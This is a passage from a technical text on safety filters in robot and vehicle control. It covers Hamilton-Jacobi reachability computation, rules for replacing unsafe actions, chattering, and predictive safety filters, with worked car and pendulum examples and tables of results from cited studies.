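A solver stores V at every grid point and updates every point in each backup. A grid with M points for each of n state variables has Mⁿ points, so the run time is proportional to the horizon but exponential in the number of state variables, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) explains. At 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points and a system with four needs 100 million. Six variables need a trillion points, or 4 terabytes of memory at four bytes each. A full drone model typically has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate.

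In their 2023 review, Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for grid-based computation at six continuous state variables. But Borquez and colleagues considered grids unsuitable for a rocket-landing problem with six, and used a neural network instead.

*OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) reports a solver that is about ten times faster than earlier toolboxes and can handle more dimensions. But at 100 grid points per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of points by 100, so a tenfold speed-up doesn't offset the added computation for even one more variable. Larger gains require reducing the size of the problem.

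### Splitting the problem, reusing answers and skipping the grid

Decomposition splits a system into parts that a solver can handle separately. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) applies it to a quadrotor model with ten state variables. Near hover, the two horizontal directions and the vertical one have separate controls and wind disturbances, so the model splits into two parts with four variables and one with two. The solver can rebuild the ten-dimensional sets from the results. At 100 grid points per variable, this reduces the total from 10²⁰ points to about 200 million.

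Systems cannot always be split this cleanly. Suppose a car has a wall ahead and a truck closing in from behind. Braking avoids the wall and accelerating avoids the truck, so two separate calculations would each find a safe action, but no single action avoids both. Bansal and colleagues report that exact decomposition still works for some systems whose parts share states, controls or disturbances. For others, engineers can remove a variable from the model and treat it as a disturbance. The result is then conservative, because the imaginary opponent may choose values that the variable would never take.

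A warm start begins the computation from the old value function instead of from g when the problem changes, for instance when a drone picks up a load. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) proves that the resulting safe set never includes unsafe states and that it is exact for many common problems.

This follows from the recursion. The first backup takes a minimum with g, so its result is no higher than the standard starting point. After that, the warm-started values never exceed those of a standard run one backup behind, so they can't converge to anything above the true V. If the old function is nowhere below the new V, as when the designer widens the range of possible winds, the values can't fall below the new V either, and the solver finds the exact answer. If the old function is too low, as can happen when the range narrows, the values may stay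 too low, like the constant false solution above, and the result may be more cautious than necessary.

In the paper's examples, which include a ten-variable quadcopter whose mass and disturbances change, warm starts were 1.6 times faster than the standard method. This speedup is useful for updating a safe set but doesn't change how the amount of computation grows. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) uses warm starts to update the safe set as a machine learns more about its disturbances. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) starts from a candidate barrier function, a designer's attempt to describe a safe set. At every stage, the resulting safe set lies inside the one a standard run would have.

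For linear systems, the *Hopf formula* gives the value at a single state and time without a grid. It does this by solving an optimisation problem with one unknown per state variable, so a system with ten variables requires a search for ten numbers instead of a ten-dimensional table. Bansal and colleagues describe solvers that start the search from several points, since a single search can get stuck at a local optimum. Later methods handle nonlinear systems by approximating them as linear and treating the approximation error as another adversarial disturbance. These methods give fast answers for individual states or cautious approximations of the set, but they don't compute the whole boundary at once.

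### Solving inside the control loop

Engineers have traditionally computed V before deployment, often over minutes or hours, and had the machine look up the stored values. These values become wrong if the model changes. In October 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* described the calculation as requiring too much computation to repeat for every newly observed environment.

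*Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute the whole tube between control steps. Weekly and Bayen timed it on a workstation and on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed to be built into robots.

| Problem | Points per variable | Total points | Workstation | Robot computer |
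|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-vehicle collision, 3 variables | 51 | 132,651 | 8.9 ms | 29 ms |
| Two-vehicle collision, 3 variables | 101 | 1,030,301 | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| Pursuit and evasion, 4 variables | 31 | 923,521 | 16 ms | 54 ms |
| Pursuit and evasion, 4 variables | 51 | 6,765,201 | 222 ms | – |

On the workstation, the solver was 6 to 17 times faster than an established library at the same numerical precision. Both computers can solve each problem on its coarser grid within 0.1 s, the time step of the car's controller.

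Run time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the four-variable problem, going from 31 to 51 points per variable multiplies the number of points by about 7 but the run time by more than 13. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, because the calculation becomes unstable if information has to cross too many cells in one step. If the time per point stayed the same, a fifth variable at 31 points would raise the 16 ms to about half a second, and a sixth would raise it to about 16 seconds. Weekly and Bayen say that the speedups "only move the constants" and recommend decomposition or neural approximations above four variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural method on problems with up to 80 dimensions, but such approximations raise questions about guarantees, which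 a later section discusses.

Numerical choices also affect the safe set. With default settings, the new solver's tube for the four-variable problem was 7.1–7.5% smaller than the established library's, so it classified more states as safe. Most of the difference came from how the two programs treat the outer edge of the grid, which the tube touches in this problem, and the rest from how much they smooth the solution. With both settings matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6%. The lower-precision arithmetic that makes the new solver fast changed at most 0.1% of the tube's cells. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain, and the gap under default settings is a reason to choose a grid that extends well beyond the tube.

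Weekly and Bayen demonstrated the solver in closed loop by simulating six quadcopters fighting wildfires in shifting wind. The solver repeatedly computed which quadcopter could reach each place first, taking 4 ms per update, and the fleet put out all three fires. This tested the solver on a dispatch problem, and Weekly and Bayen leave to future work a test of it as a safety filter on a robot whose disturbances change during its mission.

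## How the filter replaces an unsafe action

When the task controller proposes an unsafe action, the filter usually has several safe ones to choose from. The choice affects how smoothly the machine moves, how much of its task it completes and sometimes whether it stays safe. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), researchers have paid relatively little attention to this part of the filter, and most existing filters intervene in an all-or-nothing way.

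The common rules all use the worst next value, which is the value of the next state under the worst allowed disturbance:

Q(x, u) = min_d V(f(x, u, d))

An action is safe if Q(x, u) is zero or more.

### Three rules on one state of the car

*Switching* passes the proposed action if it is safe and otherwise applies the safest action, π*(x):

u = u_task if Q(x, u_task) ≥ 0, otherwise u = π*(x)

*Projection* applies the safe action closest to the proposed one:

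u = the action that minimises ‖u − u_task‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ 0

If the proposed action is safe, the closest safe action is the proposed action itself. Switching and projection therefore override the same actions and differ only in what they replace them with.

A *barrier condition* also selects the closest action, but from a smaller set:

u = the action that minimises ‖u − u_task‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − γ)V(x)

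The designer chooses γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the machine may use at most a fifth of its remaining margin in each step, so it has to slow its approach as the margin shrinks. With γ = 1, the rule is the same as projection.

In the first section, the filter rejected coasting when the car was 25.5 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. The three rules replace coasting in different ways. The car's margin, V = s − v²/16, is 0.5 m, and braking at a m/s² for one step changes it to −1.5 + 0.255a − 0.000625a².

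| Rule | Margin required after the step | Braking applied | Margin after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | none (safest action) | 8.0 m/s² | 0.5 m |
| Projection | 0 m | 6.0 m/s² | 0 m |
| Barrier condition, γ = 0.2 | 0.4 m | 7.6 m/s² | 0.4 m |

Projection makes the smallest change, but it uses up the whole margin, so the car must then brake fully until it stops.

The barrier condition differs most from the other rules when the car is farther from the wall. Coasting at 20 m/s reduces the margin by 2 m per step, which is more than a fifth of the margin once the car is less than 35 m away. If the car coasts from 35 m, the barrier filter allows the first step and then brakes at 1.6, 2.8, 3.8 and 4.5 m/s² in the next four. The other filters let the car coast until it is 25 m from the wall, where only full braking is safe. The barrier filter brakes more gently, but it overrides many actions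 that were safe.

### Value functions as barrier functions

Barrier conditions also work with functions other than V. A *control barrier function* h is zero or positive on some safe set and negative outside it, and every state in the set must have an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) uses the discrete-time condition h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), where x′ is the next state. If h is not negative now, it can't be negative after an action that meets this condition, so the set is control invariant.

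The set may be much smaller than the maximal safe set, so a designer can sometimes write h by hand. But it is hard to find an h for which the machine's limited brakes or motors can always satisfy the condition. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods for constructing h tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly.

The value function from the previous section always satisfies the condition. By its recursion, V(x) is at most the worst next value of the safest action, so inside the safe set that action satisfies Q(x, u) ≥ V(x) ≥ (1 − γ)V(x), whatever γ is.

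Borquez and colleagues prove the continuous-time counterpart for states where V has a gradient. Their condition limits the rate at which the margin falls:

∇V(x) · f(x, u, d*) ≥ −cV(x)

Here d* is the worst disturbance, and c is a rate per second. For a car that updates its action every 0.1 s, c = 2 corresponds roughly to γ = 0.2. Because any c ≥ 0 works, engineers can adjust it while the machine is running without recomputing V. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, the condition is linear in the action, and the filter solves a small quadratic program at each step.

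With sampled control, Hsu and colleagues also require c to be less than one divided by the time step, which is 10 per second for the car. Above that limit, a single step could use up more than the entire margin.

Rules that rely on the gradient can fail at the creases in V described in the previous section. Borquez and colleagues tested two remedies in simulation, and both kept the vehicle safe. One takes the slope from one side of the crease, and the other replaces V with a smooth neural approximation that marks slightly more states as unsafe. An optimisation can also fail to produce an answer, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback for that case among the requirements for a safety filter. A switching filter avoids this problem because it only looks up the safest action.

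### Switching, projection and blending compared

Borquez and colleagues call the three rules least restrictive, smooth least restrictive and smooth blending. They compared the rules on a simulated blimp that had to reach a goal among spherical obstacles. The blimp moved forward at 2 m/s in winds of up to 0.5 m/s, and its task controller ignored the obstacles.

Switching took the least computing time of the three filters, but its commands were jerky and jumped to the limits of the controls. Projection reduced both the control effort and the jerk. With both filters, the blimp cut slightly into obstacles, which Borquez and colleagues attribute to the finite grid and time step. The blending filter kept the blimp clear of the obstacles but needed more computing time because it solved an optimisation problem at every step. With c = 4 the blimp passed fairly close to the obstacles, while with c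 = 0.75 it took a winding and inefficient route. A filter with a hand-built barrier function behaved much like the blending filter with c = 4, but performed somewhat worse because it treated more states as unsafe.

They then ran the filters on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, driving at 0.3 m/s through a field of obstacles. This time the switching and projection filters intervened when V fell to 0.05 instead of zero, and the robot did not collide under any of the filters. Switching forced it into the sharpest possible turns, and projection again gave smoother control. Blending with c = 0.5 kept the robot farthest from the obstacles but required more control effort and produced more jerk than blending with c = 2.

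Borquez and colleagues recommend blending with a high c. The tests support that choice for small and slow systems with a precomputed V, but they don't provide a way to choose c. The best value depends on the machine, the obstacles and the task controller.

### Chattering

A filter can also alternate rapidly between the task controller's action and its own correction, which engineers call *chattering*. Suppose a switching filter has to keep the car at or below 20 m/s on an empty road, and the task controller always proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². The margin is 20 − v, so the safest action is full braking. At 19.8 m/s, another step of acceleration would take the car over the limit, so the filter brakes and the speed drops to 19.0 m/s. The task controller then accelerates to 19.3, 19.6 and 19.9 m/s, and the filter brakes again. The car brakes fully almost three times a second.

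Projection would let the car reach 20 m/s and then hold that speed. With γ = 0.2, the barrier condition would start to reduce the acceleration at 18.5 m/s.

Chattering makes the ride uncomfortable, and *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance among its effects on real machines. It can also undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that engineers may not have tested the dynamics model on such rapid changes of input, so the model's error may exceed the assumed bound.

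Some simple remedies for chattering work poorly. One is hysteresis, in which the filter switches on at one threshold and off at another. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a smoothed form of hysteresis, but chattering remains visible in the results. Another remedy is to smooth the sensor signals before they reach the filter. In the simulations of *The Space-Time Transform*, this eliminated the chattering, but no run was safe. The delay removed the current command from the barrier condition, so the filter could no longer influence the machine. Adding a spatial buffer made every run safe but left extreme chattering.

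### Looking past the next correction

Projection can cause chattering too, because it minimises only the current correction, not later ones. It may let the machine come very close to the boundary and then need a large correction to keep it inside. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw this in predictive filters, which search at every step for a safe plan over several steps (the next section explains them). The standard version keeps the first action of the plan close to the proposed one and uses the rest only to show that a safe continuation exists. In simulation, it chattered even with a very accurate model.

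Their alternative penalises corrections over the next M steps:

minimise Σ wⱼ ‖π_task(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖²  for j = 0, …, M − 1

The filter simulates the task controller on the dynamics model to estimate which actions it will propose later. The weights wⱼ shrink by 15% per step because distant predictions matter less. The predictions and weights don't change the safety constraints, so they affect only which safe plan the filter picks.

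The filter was tested on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. The task controller tried to fly the drone 1.5 m to either side of the centre, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 m. Each flight had 497 control steps, and the table gives averages over five flights.

| Filter | Variation in the command | Largest correction | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.3 m/s | 0.46 m | 76 |
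| One step, with a penalty on changes in the command | 15.9 m/s | 0.44 m | 299 |
| Five steps | 13.7 m/s | 0.42 m | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.2 m/s | 0.30 m | 194 |

Near the boundary, the ten-step filter reduced the drone's oscillation from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. But its intervention rate rose from 15% to 39%, because it made small corrections early. A low intervention rate therefore does not always mean that a filter is good. In simulation, penalising changes in the command also had the drawback of altering rapid commands even when they were safe.

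Looking ten steps ahead increased the solving time by about 60% in simulation. The method also needs a task controller that the filter can query about future states, which rules out a human pilot.

The rule for replacing unsafe actions can determine whether a heavy machine completes its task. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) simulated a 23.2-ton loader on a path with several obstacles. With the one-step filter, the loader began to chatter in front of the first obstacle after 27 seconds and never got past it. With a multi-step filter, the loader got around every obstacle in 177 seconds but strayed from the path by 3.6 m on average. They then added a penalty for deviations between the predicted positions of the loader's front and rear bodies and the task controller's plan, which reduced the average error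 to 1.5 m and the time to 137 seconds.

Only this last filter ran on the real loader. The reference path was 0.75 m from a wall, less than half the loader's 3 m width, but the filter kept the loader's side about half a metre from the wall.

Autenrieb and colleagues avoid the long optimisation by training a neural network to estimate the total squared correction that will follow from each state. Their filter keeps the barrier condition as a strict constraint and uses the network only to choose among the actions that satisfy it. A bad estimate can therefore lead to unnecessary corrections but can't make the filter accept an unsafe action.

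In 100 simulated quadrotor flights around two obstacles, this filter's total correction averaged 101.3, about half the 200.5 of an ordinary barrier filter. A predictive filter with a 15-step horizon averaged only 83.8, but took 25 ms per step instead of 3.3 ms. All the training and test flights used the same two obstacles, so the results don't show how well the network would work with a new layout.

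### Acting before the boundary

The formulas at the start of this section check the next state. Many filters instead use a value function computed for continuous time and switch only when the current state reaches the boundary. That is too late if the controller acts only at sampled times. At 25.5 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car still has a positive margin, so such a filter lets it coast. By the next check, the car can no longer stop in time, and it hits the wall at almost 5 m/s even under full braking.

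The usual remedy is a fixed buffer, like the 0.05 on the Turtlebot, but the margin a machine can lose in one step depends on its state. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it can lose 2.8 m of margin in a step at 20 m/s but only 0.7 m at 5 m/s. A buffer large enough for 20 m/s therefore makes the filter intervene earlier than necessary at 5 m/s.

Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, calculates the buffer from the dynamics. The method treats the backward reachable tube as a new failure set and finds every state from which the machine could enter it within one time step. For this calculation, the task controller counts as an opponent too, since it might propose the worst possible action. An ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi solver can do this if it starts from V, runs backwards for one time step and minimises over both the action and the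 disturbance. If the result is V_Δ, the switching rule becomes

u = u_task if V_Δ(x) > 0, otherwise u = π*(x)

At 20 m/s, the car's filter would take control 27.8 m from the wall, even if the task controller were about to brake, because the rule doesn't depend on the proposed action. Checking the state that the proposed action is predicted to lead to is less restrictive, but the filter then has to make that prediction at every step.

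Borquez tested the method on a simulated robot that drove at a constant 0.3 m/s among four obstacles and could only steer. The table gives the number of safe runs out of 100.

| Time step | Original boundary | Expanded boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

The improvement is large, but between 14 and 33 of every 100 runs still failed, even though the simulation used an exact model and perfect knowledge of the robot's state. The expansion makes the filter switch in time, but the value function still assumes that the safe controller can change its action continuously, whereas the simulated robot had to hold each action for a whole time step. Grid error may also have contributed, since the median penetration into obstacles in the failed runs was 6–16 mm, less than the 2 cm grid spacing.

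The robot did better with longer time steps, even though they normally make control harder. Borquez's likely explanation is that a longer step produces a larger expansion, and because the real task controller doesn't behave as badly as assumed in the calculation, the extra margin makes up for other errors. The study didn't compare the expansion with a well-tuned fixed buffer, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the new boundary's shape and how much from its size.

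### When the policy proposes several manoeuvres

All these rules start from a single proposed action or plan. A learned policy may instead produce several manoeuvres with a probability for each, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. Averaging them could steer the vehicle into the obstacle. Correcting only the most likely manoeuvre can leave the vehicle stuck if that route is blocked, because the safe plan closest to it may be to stop in front of the blockage.

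Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, keep all the manoeuvres in the calculation. They represent the policy's output as a Gaussian mixture, in which manoeuvre m has a weight αₘ, an average trajectory μₘ and a spread Σₘ. The filter then looks for the trajectory that satisfies the constraints and has the highest probability density under the whole mixture:

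minimise −log Σₘ αₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ)

Here x is the whole planned trajectory, and N is the density of a normal distribution.

For example, suppose that in one dimension a policy steers the vehicle 3 m to the left with probability 0.6 or 3 m to the right with probability 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, and everything left of centre is unsafe. Correcting the more likely manoeuvre puts the vehicle at the centre, which is not the target of either manoeuvre. Under the mixture, the position 3 m to the right is 36 times as probable as the centre, so the best solution is to go right.

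Jun and Joa tested this in a simulated car park with four possible goals, using a separately trained policy for each goal. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the manoeuvres that the combined policy initially preferred. They compared their filter with two others. One corrected only the most likely manoeuvre, and the other corrected all four separately and chose the result with the highest predicted reward. The table shows how many of 50 runs reached a goal.

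| Layout and horizon | Likeliest only | Each separately | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, 1 s | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Blocked, 2 s | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open, 1 s | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open, 2 s | 50 | 17 | 49 |

None of the filters allowed a collision, so they differed only in whether the car made progress. In the open layout with the longer horizon, correcting the most likely manoeuvre worked just as well and earned a higher average reward. The mixture filter solves one optimisation per step however many manoeuvres there are. With four manoeuvres and the 2 s horizon, it took about 80 ms, within the simulation's 0.1 s time step, while correcting the manoeuvres separately took 237–351 ms.

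The solver may still miss the best manoeuvre, because it finds only local optima. In the one-dimensional example, the density falls at first as the vehicle moves right from the centre, so a search that starts at the centre can stay there.

The filter also has no terminal safe set, and Jun and Joa state that it doesn't guarantee a solution at the next step. Their simulated car could easily avoid a collision by stopping, because it could cut its speed from 3 m/s to zero in a single time step. A car that needs 25 m to stop can't do that, so the absence of collisions in these tests is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on one.

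## Predictive safety filters: finding a backup plan at every step

A *predictive safety filter* computes an answer only for the machine's current state, while a filter based on a value function needs one for every state before the machine starts. At each control step, the predictive filter searches for a plan that begins with an action close to the proposed one and ends in a terminal safe set. If such a plan exists, its first action is safe.

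The search is based on model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and then plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, used it to build a safety filter for nonlinear machines that use reinforcement learning. Their filter's safe set consists of the states for which the search has a solution, so nobody has to compute or store the set. This avoids the exponential growth of a grid but, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, moves the computation from the design stage into the control loop.

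### The search as an optimisation problem

The filter chooses a sequence of N actions, u₀ to u_(N−1):

minimise ‖u₀ − u_task‖ subject to

- x₀ = the present state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U, for i = 0, …, N − 1
- x_N ∈ Ω_f

Here X is the constraint set, U contains the actions the machine can perform, and Ω_f is the terminal safe set. Only the first action appears in the objective, because the filter searches again before the machine needs the second. The filter computes the other actions to prove that a safe continuation exists. If a safe plan can start with the proposed action, the smallest change is zero and the filter passes the action.

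Suppose the car is 25.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the task controller proposes to coast. The filter plans 26 steps (2.6 s) ahead, and Ω_f contains the states in which the car has stopped short of the wall. No plan that starts with coasting reaches Ω_f. The plan that changes the proposed input least brakes at 6 m/s² in the first step, at 8 m/s² in the next 24 and at 2 m/s² in the last, which stops the car right at the wall. The projection rule also gave 6 m/s², but it needed a formula for the maximal safe set, while the search needs only the model, the limits and the fact that a stopped car is safe.

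### Why there is always another plan

If the filter finds a plan now, it must also be able to find one at the next step. This property is called *recursive feasibility*, and the proof works by shifting the old plan. We assume for now that the model is exact and that a controller π_f can keep the machine inside Ω_f.

Let u₀*, …, u*_(N−1) be the plan at step k, and x₁*, …, x_N* the states it predicts. The machine applies u₀* and arrives in x₁*. At step k + 1, consider the plan

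u₁*, u₂*, …, u*_(N−1), π_f(x_N*)

All but the last of these actions take the machine through states already checked in the old plan, ending at x_N* in Ω_f. The last action keeps the machine in Ω_f. The shifted plan therefore meets every constraint, so the new search has at least one solution. The proposed action can't change this, since it appears only in the objective. The same argument applies at every later step.

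For the car, the shifted plan brakes at 8 m/s² for 24 steps and at 2 m/s² for one, then keeps the car still. In terms of the general safety filter theorem, the backup policy is the stored plan followed by π_f.

### When the full horizon has no solution

The 2018 filter places a weaker condition on its terminal set. Once the machine reaches this set, a controller must be able to keep it within its limits, but the machine may leave the set. This makes the set easier to find, but the last step of the proof no longer holds, because the extra action may take the machine out of Ω_f. The full search can then fail even though the machine is safe.

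Wabersich and Zeilinger handle this with a shrinking horizon. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It searches for a plan of N steps. If it finds one, it applies the first action and notes the time.
2. If it finds none, and the last full plan is j steps old with j < N, it searches for a plan of N − j steps.
3. If the last full plan is N or more steps old, it applies the terminal controller.

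The second search always has a solution, because the unused part of the old plan still works. That plan needs no extra action at the end, so the terminal set Ω_f doesn't have to be invariant. The machine is in Ω_f by the time the horizon reaches zero. While the horizon is shortened, the filter still picks the action closest to the proposed one, so the task controller keeps some influence. The filter returns to the full horizon as soon as a full plan exists again.

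Their test on a pendulum, described below, used a terminal set of this kind. The set contains the states in which the pendulum is within 30° of hanging straight down and moving at no more than 30° per second, and the terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum at 30° that is still moving outwards leaves the set, but it swings only about a degree further before falling back, well short of the nearest limit, at 60°.

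### Building a terminal set

For machines with a resting point, engineers can construct an invariant terminal set from a simple feedback controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, set out a procedure:

1. Approximate the dynamics near the resting point with a linear model.
2. Find a linear feedback u = Kx and a function xᵀPx that falls at every step under this feedback. Here x is measured from the resting point.
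3. Take the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ γ, with γ small enough that every state in it, and every action the feedback would take there, respects the limits.
4. Use the nonlinear model to look for a state in the ellipsoid whose next state lies outside. If there is one, reduce γ and look again.

The fourth step is a nonconvex optimisation problem, so a solver may miss the worst state. The paper suggests restarting the solver from random points, which finds the worst state with high probability but doesn't prove that the set is invariant.

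The small safe set that Wabersich and colleagues built for their inverted pendulum is an ellipsoid of this kind. It extends to 0.18 rad, while the constraints allow 0.3 rad, and it covers about 17% of the allowed states. The motor's 3 N·m torque limit determines this size, because the feedback would require more torque than that in a larger ellipsoid.

Searching for a backup plan enlarges the safe region beyond the terminal set. In the 2021 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a car travelling at about 5 m/s that had to stay within 2 m of a centre line. The terminal set extends only about a third of a metre to either side. With a horizon of 50 steps (2.5 s), the filter's safe set reaches the 2 m limits, except when the car is pointing outwards.

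A designer can therefore enlarge the safe set with a longer horizon or a larger terminal set. For the car driving towards the wall, the terminal set could contain all speeds up to some value, provided the car still has room to stop. The earlier table gave the highest speed that can pass the filter at any distance when every plan must end with the car stopped. This table adds two larger terminal sets.

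| Horizon | Terminal set: stopped | Up to 8 m/s | Up to 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s | 12 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 8 m/s | 16 m/s | 24 m/s |
| 2 s | 16 m/s | 24 m/s | 32 m/s |

Adding one second to the horizon has the same effect as raising the terminal set's speed limit by 8 m/s. Defining a larger terminal set requires the stopping-distance formula, so the designer has to solve the low-speed part of the problem in advance. A longer horizon doesn't require the formula, but the solver has to choose more actions at every step.

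The horizon can still be much shorter than good driving requires. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, observe that a filter only has to check whether hard braking would bring the car down to a safe speed. The task controller handles the much longer planning needed for comfortable driving.

### Leaving room for model error

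With an inexact model, the machine doesn't arrive exactly in x₁*, and the rest of the old plan may now cross a limit. The 2018 filter guards against this by making each plan stay further inside the limits the further ahead it looks. It first scales every limit to 1, so that an angle limit of 185° becomes α/185° ≤ 1. At step i of the plan, it replaces the 1 with 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ)

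The designer chooses ε. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well a controller could steer the machine back to a planned path. Each step would shrink the distance from the path to at most √ρ times its previous value. The formula is the sum of ε, √ρ·ε, (√ρ)²·ε and so on.

These increments let the shifted plan work again. Suppose the machine ends its first step slightly off the plan. A tracking controller could steer it back, so that after i more steps the gap is at most √ρ^i times its original size. The old plan's state i + 1 is now state i of the new plan, where the limit is looser by εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ = √ρ^i·ε. The gap and the extra room shrink at the same rate, so if the first gap is small enough compared with ε, the corrected plan fits within the limits at every step. The filter never has to run the tracking controller, because the proof only requires that one exists.

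For the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. The angle limits are −60° and 185°, measured from hanging straight down.

| Step of the plan | Tightening | Angles allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −60° to 185° |
| 5 | 10% | −54° to 167° |
| 10 | 20% | −48° to 149° |
| 20 (terminal set) | 38% | −19° to 19° instead of −30° to 30° |

With ρ = 0.99, a controller closes only about 0.5% of the gap per step, so the tightening accumulates almost linearly. By step 58 it would exceed 100%, and no state would satisfy the tightened limits. So when the model is inexact, a longer horizon doesn't always enlarge the safe set. If ρ were 0.5, the tightening would never exceed 7%, however long the horizon.

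The theorem in the 2018 paper states that for any ε there is a model error small enough for the filter to work. The proof contains a formula for that error, but the paper recommends finding a usable value by simulating randomly drawn models and starting states, and lowering the permitted error until every run stays within the tightened limits. In practice, the guarantee depends partly on how well those samples cover the possible models and starting states.

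### Planning only where the model is good

A learned model is accurate near its training data and poor elsewhere. A single error bound for all states would have to cover the worst state, and constraints tightened by that much might rule out every plan. The filter avoids this with one more constraint. For each state and action, the model supplies a set of plausible errors, and every step of the plan must keep this set within the permitted error. The filter can't plan through regions where the model is too uncertain, so it keeps the machine out of them. As the machine gathers data, the region in which the filter can plan grows.

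The guarantee is probabilistic. If the plausible sets contain the true error at all times with probability p, the machine stays within its limits at all times with probability at least p. A later section covers how to obtain such sets from data. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem for neural networks that predict a distribution over next states.

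Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the complete method on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing itself upright. It weighed 0.15 kg, was half a metre long and had a motor too weak to hold it out horizontally. It was not allowed to go more than 5° past upright, which ruled out the usual approach of swinging past the top and correcting. At first, the model had data only from around the hanging position. The filter planned 20 steps (one second) ahead, and every plan had to end near the hanging position, so the pendulum could rise only as far as it could still safely come down.

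The task controller pushed one way with full torque and then the other, and learned when to switch. After eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the upright position without having broken a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

The experiment shows that exploration and filtering can work together, but it is weak evidence for the probabilistic guarantee. The task controller had only one number to learn, and the paper shows one learning run in simulation. The plausible error in each variable was also only one standard deviation of the model's prediction, which a normally distributed error exceeds about a third of the time.

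### Feedback, noise and imperfect sensors

Many later filters include the tracking controller explicitly. They plan a path z with actions v for an undisturbed machine, and apply

u = v + K(x − z)

The feedback K keeps the real state x inside a *tube* around the planned path, and the plan must leave room for the whole tube. Designers usually fix K in advance, which makes the tube wider than necessary in some situations.

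Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*, let the solver choose the feedback together with the plan. For linear machines, system level synthesis turns this joint problem into a quadratic program by optimising directly over how each disturbance affects later states and actions. They tested the filter on a two-variable model that resembles a spacecraft turning about one axis. Its safe set was almost as large as the maximal one and much larger than that of the filter with a fixed K. Its largest corrections were also smaller.

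They also built a faster but more restrictive version that does all the optimising in advance. It stores a simple box of states and a feedback policy that returns the machine to the box within N steps. During operation, the filter checks whether the proposed action keeps the machine in the box, and otherwise follows the stored policy.

| Filter | Time per step on a laptop |
|---|---|
| Fixed feedback | 4.8 ± 1.8 ms |
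| Feedback optimised with the plan | 65.7 ± 20.0 ms |
| Everything computed in advance | 0.031 ± 0.028 ms |

Random noise with no upper bound, such as normally distributed gusts, can very rarely push the machine to a state from which no plan exists. In the 2019 paper, Wabersich and colleagues therefore start each new plan from the predicted state z instead of the measured state x. Noise never affects z, so the shifted plan always works, and the feedback keeps x near z with a chosen probability. This probability applies to each step separately, not to the whole operation as in the 2018 paper.

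The filters described so far also assume that the machine knows its state. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, add an estimator that produces a state estimate with a bound on its error. The filter predicts how this bound and the effect of disturbances will develop, and keeps the plan far enough from the limits to allow for both. They simulated it on a mass on a spring with only a noisy position sensor. The mass started close to its position limit and was moving towards it. The unfiltered commands took it past the limit immediately, while the filter kept it within the limit for all 60 steps. However, the estimator started with the exact state, so the test didn't cover a poor initial estimate.

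### Simulating one fixed backup

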